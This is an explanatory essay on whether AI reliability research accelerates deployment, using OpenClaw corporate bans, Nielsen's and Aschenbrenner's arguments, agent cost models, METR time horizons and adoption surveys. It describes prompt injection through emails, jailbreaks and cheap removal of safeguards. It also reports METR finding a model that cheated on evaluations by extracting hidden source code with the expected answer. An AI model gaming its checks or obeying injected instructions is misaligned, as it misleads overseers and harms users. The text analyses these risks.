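# Reliability and robustness research as an enabler of AI deployment

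## The claim that safer AI spreads faster

Reliability and robustness research is the branch of AI safety that tries to make models more dependable, so that they make fewer false statements, work more steadily over long tasks and better resist manipulation. Many researchers do it to prevent harm, and AI companies also want it because dependable models are easier to sell. Some people who worry about advanced AI therefore conclude that if faults are what keeps buyers from trusting AI with important work, fixing them also speeds up adoption, brings in money and hastens the training of stronger, perhaps more dangerous models.

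The technology firm Valere's response to OpenClaw in early 2026 shows the beginning of this at the scale of one firm. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a model that takes actions over many steps through tools such as a browser or a code editor. An employee brought it up at work on 29 January, and Valere's leadership banned it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears*, which draws on a report in Wired. One worry was that strangers could email instructions to an agent that reads its owner's inbox. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email, turn it against its user's wishes. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, an excerpt from the same Wired report, adds that Valere allowed 60 days for securing the tool and expected whoever managed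 it to have "a winner".

Other firms reacted the same way. Jason Grad, who runs a startup with 20 employees, told them to keep the agent off all company hardware, and a Meta executive warned his team that they could lose their jobs for running it on their regular work laptops. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the bans alongside flaws such as a way to bypass the login. Yet the lack of restrictions was also what attracted users. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026). There was demand for the agent, security flaws limited its use, and at least one firm expected fixing them to be profitable. But that expectation doesn't show that anyone would buy a safer version, and Valere's response is only distant evidence about what developers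 would spend on training.

### Reliability, robustness, honesty and alignment

People use these four words loosely, and a good part of the dispute comes from that. Suppose a firm does install an email agent.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does a task correctly across repeated runs and ordinary changes in conditions. A reliable agent that files invoices does so correctly every day, even when a supplier changes the layout. Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. If a stranger's email orders a robust agent to forward the payroll, the agent ignores the order and keeps filing invoices. Honesty is whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true, including about its own conduct and uncertainty. An honest agent that deletes an email thread by mistake reports the mistake. Alignment is whether a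 system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. A misaligned agent told to get the inbox down to zero might delete the mail instead of answering it.

An agent can file invoices without error for a year and then be deceived by the first malicious email it receives. It can also be honest but wrong. More worryingly, a system with unintended aims could work very reliably as long as doing so served those aims.

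| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often a model's statements or answers are correct | 93 of 100 answers about tax deadlines are right |
| Hallucination | A false statement that a model presents as fact | A citation of a court case that never took place |
| Calibration | The match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right | Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right |
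| Jailbreak | An input from a user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse | A user disguises a forbidden request as a scene in a play |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempted attacks in a test that make the model misbehave | 12 of 200 hostile emails work: 6% |
| Autonomy | How much an agent does before a person reviews or approves its work | It sends forty replies before anyone looks |
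| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | At a one-hour, 50% horizon, it completes half of the tasks that take an expert an hour |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly | Raters prefer the politer of two replies, and training makes such replies more likely |
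| Safeguards | Measures around a model, such as classifiers and access limits, that prevent or block harmful use or action | A filter stops outgoing mail that contains passwords |

### Five links

The full claim is a causal chain, and each link needs certain things to be true.

1. *Research improves reliability or robustness.* The gain has to come from this research, and not from larger models or routine engineering that would have delivered it anyway. It also has to survive outside the laboratory, where attackers change their methods.
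2. *Buyers grant more access and autonomy.* Faults have to be what holds buyers back, as opposed to price, law or having no use for the thing. The improvement must also be large enough for them to care. Say researchers cut an attack success rate from 20% to 2%. If an agent then reads a hundred hostile emails, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%. A sensible firm might keep the inbox closed.
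3. *Use and revenue grow.* Wider permissions have to turn into paid work, and the money has to reach the companies that train the strongest models. OpenClaw is open source, so some of the profit from securing it could go to whoever does the securing.
4. *Revenue and investor confidence pay for larger training runs.* Money has to be a real limit on training, alongside chips, electricity and staff. Developers also have to spend the extra money on training and not just on serving their new customers.
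5. *Stronger and riskier systems arrive sooner.* Larger runs have to bring forward the date of stronger models, and not merely change which company gets there first. The added danger then has to exceed whatever protection the research bought.

The last link also assumes that sooner is worse. *A note about differential technological development* supports this by arguing that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, so extra staff cannot shorten it and acceleration leaves less time to do it. Someone who thinks the important alignment research requires experiments on stronger models will care much less about the lost months.

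Losses compound along a causal chain. If each of five links passed on 90% of the effect it received, 59% of the original effect would remain at the end, and if each passed on half, about 3% would. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why finding each step plausible doesn't justify a strong conclusion about the whole chain.

However, the links need not operate in order. In *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI*, a Bloomberg column written after OpenClaw had passed to OpenAI, Parmy Olson (2026) credits the agent with helping to set off a $2 trillion sell-off in software stocks. Firms were banning it in those same weeks. She also warns that making such agents secure enough for businesses could take longer than the market realised. If she is right, investors had priced in the access before buyers granted it. Reliability research may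 then matter less for raising money than for meeting investors' expectations afterwards.

### Nielsen's argument

The strongest statement of the claim is in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), which calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". Nielsen means the methods behind commercial chatbots, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow written principles. Michael Nielsen worked on quantum computing, wrote a book about neural networks and took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015.

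His evidence is the contrast between ChatGPT and Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that users quickly taught racial slurs and Holocaust denial. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he argues, AI would still be a minor story in the back pages of the newspaper. Alignment techniques made the later systems attractive to customers, usable as a base for other products, profitable for investors and acceptable to governments. He compares these techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs went off at random, no one would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat to humanity.

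The bomb comparison works better for some faults than others. A bomb that explodes by chance kills the people who own it. An agent that hands its owner's files to a stranger also hurts its owner, who therefore has every reason to insist on a repair. There is far less commercial pressure to fix a model that helps its owner hurt somebody else. Chatbots also sell well despite their faults, whereas a bomb with a random fuse is useless. Nielsen (2025) himself, in *ASI existential risk*, described the models of the day as still subject to hallucination, and ChatGPT as one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. Reliability comes in degrees, and the comparison doesn't show how much each improvement increases adoption. The claim about the newspaper is also a guess, though a reasonable one.

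People who quote the first half of Nielsen's argument tend to drop the second, in which he argues that guardrails are unstable. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open-source language model for only a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Militaries, criminals and careless developers can likewise reuse the ideas behind a safe system and leave out the safeguards. Nielsen thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is the destructive power it would give whoever has it, and that controlling any single system doesn't remove that danger. He says alignment researchers are "making the commercial development of ASI far more tractable", and that the protection they add won't last.

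The conclusion depends on both halves of the argument. A reader can accept all five links and still want the research done as fast as possible if they believe that the main danger is a system escaping human control and that alignment techniques will keep working.

Nielsen does not tell people to stop this work, either. In 2023 he called the situation an "alignment dilemma" and described himself as torn, since researchers also make progress most easily when they work on real systems with quick feedback. By 2025 he was more critical. He wrote that he feared many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong. He suggested that anyone choosing what to work on ask whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially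 in governance and defence. This test is useful but crude, because the same work can do both. For example, a published defence against prompt injection helps AI companies and also helps hospitals that run AI agents.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner accepts the link between alignment and deployment and welcomes it. He published the post in March 2023, along with a companion piece, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He later founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), so he has also had a financial stake in the question.

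Aschenbrenner argues that alignment could become the "binding constraint" on deploying AGI, a term from economics for the one limit that holds output down, so that loosening any other limit achieves nothing. Current training methods rely on people to supervise models. He expects this to fail as models become superhuman, because nobody can check a plan, or a program of 100,000 lines, that is beyond human understanding, and developers cannot prevent bad behaviour that they cannot detect. He also expects the public to react to AGI as suddenly and clumsily as it did to covid, when America locked down only weeks after he had despaired in February 2020 that society was ignoring the virus. Boards, regulators and security officials will then ask whether the system might go haywire, and he thinks they won't accept "probably not" as an answer.

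This argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. He asks whether anyone would deploy a future GPT-7 across the economy without being able to ensure that it won't break the law. In a footnote, he adds that even if this barrier appears in only half of possible futures, alignment is already enormously valuable commercially. In another, he says companies might then keep their alignment techniques as trade secrets, in which case other developers would not get the most careful developer's methods.

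Nielsen sees the acceleration as a drawback, while Aschenbrenner, who fears that China might get AGI first, sees it as a reason to invest. They also disagree about how the effect would unfold. Nielsen thinks every improvement to today's products helps sales a little. Aschenbrenner expects ambiguity to block deployment until there is broad consensus that a system is safe, so years of partial progress might lead to no deployment until a convincing solution allows a great deal at once. OpenClaw fits neither account neatly, because many separate gatekeepers decided whether to allow it, and their tolerance for risk varied widely. It was trending on social media while its flaws were still unfixed, but firms with client data and work accounts to protect kept it out.

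Governments have begun to repeat the optimistic version of this claim. In February 2026 the UK government announced, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that its fund for alignment research had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and praised alignment research for tackling it. The announcement contains no data on adoption, so it is mainly evidence of what the funders hope for. It also describes alignment as steering systems to "reliably act as we intend them to", which treats reliability as part of alignment and makes it easy to credit one with the commercial effects of the other. Some people in the field are unhappy with those effects. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, which replies to a long report by Aschenbrenner,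 says bluntly that alignment researchers as a group have so far mainly brought powerful AI closer.

### Three replies

Defenders of the research answer that safer deployment is its purpose, since people are going to use AI agents and are better off with ones that don't leak their files. Others think funders can pick out projects that lower risk without making products much more appealing. Another reply is that companies would fix these faults anyway to avoid losing customers.

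*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) offers some of the best support for that last reply. It describes much technical alignment as "market-supplied safety", like the engineering that keeps a toaster from electrocuting its owner. Nielsen argues that markets provide such safety well when failures harm the customer quickly and visibly, and badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with polluted rivers. An agent that leaks its owner's emails harms the customer quickly and visibly. But if companies will pay to fix that regardless, a safety researcher who joins in adds little to either acceleration or safety.

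In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023, Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, defended his work partly by arguing that somebody else would have developed the method, or a cruder substitute that worked as well. He and his main critic ended up disagreeing over whether ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by a few weeks or a few months. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists the argument that someone else would have done the work anyway as a "dangerous argument" whose downsides are much higher than they may appear. Every researcher can reason that someone else would do the same work shortly afterwards, and if they all act on it, their joint effect could be large even though each one's share is small.

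## How error rates decide what work can be handed over

A lower error rate leads a firm to hand over more work only if the drop is large enough to make doing so sensible. How large the drop must be depends on how many steps the work takes, what checking costs and how much damage an unnoticed mistake does.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a job has n steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. The chance that it completes the job is then pⁿ. Over 20 steps, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 82% of jobs, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 98%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore cuts failed jobs from about 18 in a hundred to 2. Over 100 steps, the two agents complete 37% and 90% of jobs, respectively.

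Real agents break these assumptions, often in ways that help them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and fixes none. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read about 30 failed runs from each of two models and concluded that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed.

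Errors also come in clumps. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of a hundred, gets all 20 steps wrong in that run and makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of steps right, but it completes 99% of jobs instead of the 82% given by the formula. The formula describes a fragile agent with scattered errors and is too pessimistic about most others.

### When to supervise and when to stop

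Turning a success rate into a decision takes prices, and these are invented. A person does the job for $50. An agent's attempt costs $2, and a review that catches every error costs $20. A failure that the reviewer catches costs a further $50, because a person has to redo the job. A failure that nobody catches costs $400. If s is the agent's success rate on whole jobs, the average costs are:

- agent with review: 2 + 20 + 50(1 − s)
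- agent alone: 2 + 400(1 − s)

| Agent's success rate | Person | Agent with review | Agent alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50 | $52 | $242 | Person |
| 50% | $50 | $47 | $202 | Agent with review |
| 80% | $50 | $32 | $82 | Agent with review |
| 93% | $50 | $25.50 | $30 | Agent with review |
| 95% | $50 | $24.50 | $22 | Agent alone |
| 99% | $50 | $22.50 | $6 | Agent alone |

The supervised agent costs less than the person once it succeeds more than 44% of the time, which is a low threshold. Dropping the review saves money only if the agent succeeds more than about 94.3% of the time, or about 99.7% per step for a job with 20 independent steps. If an uncaught failure costs $4,000 instead of $400, that threshold rises to about 99.5%, or 99.97% per step.

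Raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 80% saves $15 a job, but somebody still reads everything the agent produces. Raising it from 93% to 95% saves only $3.50, but the firm stops checking the agent's work. A small gain near a threshold can therefore increase an agent's autonomy more than a large gain elsewhere. Judging whether a piece of reliability research sped up deployment requires knowing how close buyers already were to such a threshold.

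Buyers differ in how reliable an agent must be before they let it work alone, because the consequences of failure are very different for a firm that drafts advertisements and one that pays invoices. Each improvement might therefore lead a few more firms to let agents work alone, which would fit Nielsen's view that every improvement helps sales a little. The sudden release that Aschenbrenner expects would require most buyers to need about the same reliability.

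A firm also has to find out whether the success rate is above the threshold. Measuring a 95% success rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 checked jobs. To be reasonably confident that the rate exceeds the 99.5% threshold, a firm would need to see about 600 jobs in a row without a failure. Many firms will keep reviewing for longer than they should under the model because they can't tell whether they have passed it.

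OpenAI's figures for its own research work, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), give a rough idea of what agents can do. They complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. At the invented prices, the shorter tasks are now just worth delegating under review, but the longer ones still aren't. The type of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for running finished models. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at list prices, so the company's real thresholds are surely different. Staff may also have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved.

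### The cost of checking

The model's results are sensitive to the price of review. If a review costs $5 instead of $20, a supervised agent is cheaper than a person once its success rate passes 14%, but an unsupervised agent is the cheapest choice only above 98.6%. Cheaper reviews therefore let firms use agents for more work while keeping people involved. If a review costs more than $42, nearly as much as doing the job, supervision is never the cheapest choice, and the firm should switch directly from a person to an unsupervised agent when the success rate reaches 88%. This result is uncomfortable because mistakes in work that is hard to check often take a long time to appear.

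METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% of speed they gain on this task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person is better value than the model, at between $0 and $3,300 depending on the model.

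Real reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch 80% of all failures, the success rate at which supervision becomes worthwhile rises from 44% to 77%. The success rate above which the agent is better left unsupervised falls slightly, to 92.9%, because review is worth less.

A firm can leave an agent unsupervised at a lower success rate if the agent reports its own failures. Suppose it admits half of them, with no false alarms, so that a person can redo those jobs for $50 each before any damage occurs. The success rate it needs then falls from 94.3% to 88.6%. Research that teaches models to report their mistakes could therefore widen autonomy without any improvement in accuracy. An agent that games its checks has the opposite effect, because failures that would have been caught and redone go unnoticed and cause more expensive damage. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June,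 it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

### Ord's half-life model

The compounding formula needs a count of steps, which real jobs rarely supply. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with time. METR had timed skilled people on software tasks and used the results to estimate each agent's 50% time horizon. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, noticed that the results roughly fitted a very simple rule, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would need. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If H is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

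S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Turning the formula round gives the length of task at which an agent reaches any success rate q:

t = H × ln q / ln 0.5

If an agent fails at a constant rate over the course of a task, the task length it can complete with 80% success is 0.32 of the length it can complete with 50% success. For 99% success, the fraction is about 1/69. An agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of a little over four minutes. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99% to 99.9% success, divides the task length by about ten.

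METR also publishes 80% horizons, so anyone can check the first of these ratios.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (newer suite) | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
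| Claude Mythos Preview (newer suite) | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the writer Ramez Naam read the four-hour figure for Mythos Preview off METR's chart. The constant-risk model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, fairly well. It is too optimistic for the later agents, by a factor of more than three for both Opus models. A buyer who took the 50% figure and assumed a constant risk would trust these later agents with tasks that are much too long.

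Part of the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons comes from how METR calculates them. It fits one smooth curve per model, with two adjustable parameters, and reads both horizons off it, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. Odd failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR (2026) refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 in March as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But those failures did happen, and a firm that hands an agent hundreds of small jobs will see similar ones.

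Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that the risk falls. The curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the timescale and k sets the direction. At k = 1 the risk is constant, and below 1 it falls. Agents cluster around 0.6 and humans come out at about 0.37. At k = 0.6 the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, closer to the measured ratios, and the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/69 to about 1/1,160. For Opus 4.5 that would be 15 seconds. Ord doesn't put much faith in such numbers, since METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and says much useful work needs that level of reliability.

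METR expects horizons at high success rates to lengthen about as fast as the 50% horizon, so the gap between them amounts to a delay. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon on the half-life model, and nearly three and a half years after it on the Weibull curve. General progress would then eventually produce dependable agents, and the commercial effect of reliability research would depend on how much sooner it made them available.

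### Long tasks or hard tasks

It isn't clear that the risk falls during a task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of ten minutes and the other half had one of ten hours, success would be 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks, whereas squaring the one-hour rate would give 22%. The risk within each task would be constant, and success would decline slowly only because nearly all the hard tasks would already fail at one hour. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish falling risk from such a mix of easy and hard tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task can, under certain assumptions. Using these, Zhao finds no clear sign of falling risk for any model, and some signs of rising risk in the strongest models on METR's original suite. The paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and its assumptions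 can't be checked on the data it uses, but it is still reason enough not to rely on Ord's revision.

OpenAI's figures show the same slow decline in success rate outside a benchmark as tasks get longer. Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. From that rate, the half-life model predicts 21% for tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%. The difference may be because its staff hand over long tasks only when they look suitable.

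Buyers can save money if they can predict which tasks an agent will fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. At the invented prices, supervising everything costs $47 a job. A firm that could sort the tasks in advance would spend $2 a job running the agent alone on the tasks it always completes, $50 having people do the tasks it always fails and $47 supervising it on the rest. The average would be $33, a saving of $14 a job. By helping firms sort tasks this way, research on calibration could increase deployment even if models made as many mistakes as before.

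### What the horizons leave out

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. METR's timings come from skilled contractors who were new to the material, so an experienced employee may finish a "two-hour task" much faster. Most of the tasks are self-contained software problems with automatic scoring. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and warned that some tasks need success rates above 98% before automating them is worthwhile. It also noted that an agent with a longer horizon may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more work. In the cost model, caught failures would then become more expensive.

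METR's time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that the best models can't do. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

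Even the 80% figures are in dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that his model, which also allows for this variation, made recent horizons about twice as long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steeply. This is hard to reconcile with an equal risk of failure in every minute.

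Workplace data suggest shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of real tasks lasting about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for vague or impossible requests. These are a sceptic's calculations from company data, but they concern the work that buyers would delegate.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The week-long horizon is presumably at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still between a tenth and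 a quarter as long, it would be between half a working day and a day and a quarter.

### The weakest step

Most work involves several contributors, so the result depends on more than the agent's part. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993. His O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, makes the value of the output depend on the quality of every step multiplied together, so excellent work at one step can't make up for a botched one elsewhere.

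A process with nine steps at 99.9% reliability and one at 90% succeeds 89% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps raises that to only 90%, whereas bringing the weak one up to 99% raises it to 98%, past the 94.3% at which the firm in the cost model would stop reviewing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. This suggests that choosing what is worth testing is a weak step in AI research, and better coding agents won't automate a research project if they can't do it.

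Because the success rates of the steps multiply, the value of improving one step also depends on how reliable the others are. Raising one step from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points to the overall success rate if the other steps always work, but only four and a half if together they work half the time. A defence against prompt injection may therefore be worth much less to a firm whose agent often loses track of its task than to one whose agent is otherwise dependable.

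This makes it hard to say how much deployment a piece of safety research caused. Suppose better general capabilities raise the success rate of the rest of the process from 50% to 99%, and safety research raises that of the last step from 90% to 99%. Overall success rises from 45% to 98%. Safety research alone would have raised it to just under 50% and better capabilities alone to 89%, and neither rate would have been high enough for the firm to stop checking.

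## What users and firms say holds them back

In the cost model, a firm lets an agent work alone once it fails rarely enough. Many firms never make that calculation because they see no use for AI or have nobody who could run it, which are the most common reasons given in official surveys. Respondents rarely cite bad output, partly because the questionnaires rarely offer it as a reason. People who build agents do name reliability as their main problem, and they are closer to the decision that matters here, which is how much an agent may do before somebody checks its work.

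Official statistics have the best samples, because the offices that produce them have no AI to sell and reach firms with no interest in it. Academic studies come next, and surveys by consultancies and vendors come last, because their sponsors often sell remedies for the problems the surveys find. But the official questions are the least relevant to what holds firms back, since they mostly concern whether a firm uses AI at all.

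### Why firms don't use AI

The US Census Bureau added detailed questions on AI to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 firms answered, around 10% of those it approached, and about 18% of firms were using AI, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The NC Department of Commerce has published North Carolina firms' reasons for not using AI in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Firms could choose several reasons. Among those with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63% said it was not applicable to their business, 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, 22% cited worries about privacy or security, 13% thought the technology wasn't mature enough, and 7% cited cost.

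Firms chose "not applicable" almost five times as often as "not mature enough", the answer closest to distrust of output. But "not mature enough" is a vague measure of unreliability, since it could mean that AI makes too many mistakes or that nobody has yet built a product for the firm's trade.

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found much the same. Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned the person responsible for technology at 3,500 private firms with at least five employees and asked which factors, if any, prevented or had prevented the firm from adopting AI. The most common answer was having no identified use for AI (71%), followed by limited skills (60%) and a lack of tools for developing AI models (48%). Fewer cited cost (23%) or ethical concerns (22%). Among firms with no plans for AI, 81% had no identified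 use for it. The listed answers did not include inaccurate output.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has more recent figures, from a June 2026 survey. It received answers from 38,637 firms, a response rate of 26.7%. When asked what had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months, 41% of firms with ten or more employees said nothing had. About 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees cited lack of expertise, which was among the most common barriers, and between 7% and 14% of firms cited cost, depending on their size. The possible answers included "lack of trust in artificial intelligence technology product safety or transparency", but none clearly covered AI that makes frequent mistakes (ONS, 2026). A separate question about what has influenced firms' use of AI does mention accuracy.

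Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, collects reasons only from firms that considered AI and didn't adopt it. In 2025 these made up 11.1% of firms with ten or more employees, according to BCCI, the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Of that group, 70.3% named a lack of expertise, which is 7.8% of all firms. AI World puts uncertainty about the legal consequences second. Euronews (2026) gave 10.5% for lack of expertise among firms with 50 to 249 employees, probably also as a share of all firms that size. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% of firms used AI in 2025, so roughly seven in ten had neither adopted nor considered it, and their reasons are missing from the figures.

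| Survey | Firms that gave reasons | Leading reason | Nearest answer to distrust of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, North Carolina, Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | Those with no plans to use AI within six months | Not applicable, 63% | Technology not mature enough, 13% |
| DSIT, Feb–May 2025 | UK firms with five or more employees | No use identified, 71% | None offered |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | Lack of expertise, 70% | None offered |
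| ONS, June 2026 | UK firms, including those that use AI | Lack of expertise among the most cited | Distrust of product safety or transparency |

"Not applicable" ranks above distrust of output in the American survey, the only one of the four that allows a direct comparison. *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes a euro area study in which lack of skills was the top obstacle for firms with little or no AI, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

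Small changes in a survey question can greatly change even simple results. In 16 surveys from around mid-2024, estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40%, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes part of the gap between America and Europe to wording. The US survey asks one general question with a few examples, whereas the European one lists eight technologies, which helps firms remember what they use. If firms need prompting to remember that they use AI, a ranking of their reasons for not using it must depend heavily on which reasons the survey lists.

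These surveys also provide little evidence about agents. Only 7% of the AI users in the DSIT survey had agentic AI, and very few of the people interviewed afterwards could define it. About a third of firms that were using or planning to use agents reported significant barriers, compared with 18% for text generation. This is consistent with more autonomous systems being harder to adopt, but it doesn't show that mistakes are the reason.

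### What people who build agents report

Reliability was the top development challenge in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents already in use. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and ran a 47-question online survey between April and November 2025. The main figures cover only the 86 of 306 survey respondents who had a system in production or in a pilot. In 68% of systems the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

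Short runs make sense because errors compound, and stopping partway lets a person catch an error before the agent builds on it. The interviewed teams also tended to release agents to their own colleagues first, since mistakes there do less damage and someone is there to notice them. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Even customer-facing agents usually assisted an expert, who made the final decision.

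This is good evidence that unreliability limits autonomy, but not that it prevents adoption, since every team in the sample had adopted agents anyway. Among teams that had compared alternatives, 83% preferred the agent to ordinary software or a person doing the work. Mistakes may not explain all of the ten-step limits, because some jobs are short and others need a human decision partway through, however good the agent is.

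The teams got much of their reliability from designing the system around the model, using fixed workflows and regular human checks. About 70% used off-the-shelf models without retraining them. At least one team kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflows, so a better model doesn't always improve the product. This complicates the claim that safety research enables deployment, because some of the reliability that users see comes from the buyer's own engineers, who may have achieved it by giving the model less to do.

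The sample was small and far from random. Pan and colleagues recruited through a Berkeley conference, an online course, an industry meetup and social networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. All survey questions were optional. Even if all 86 had answered the question about steps, sampling error alone would be about ten percentage points either way. The researchers, who came from universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, caution against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The fieldwork is almost a year old. If time horizons have doubled every four months since then, agents can now attempt tasks more than six times as long, and the ten-step limit may already have loosened.

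### Claude users and the American public

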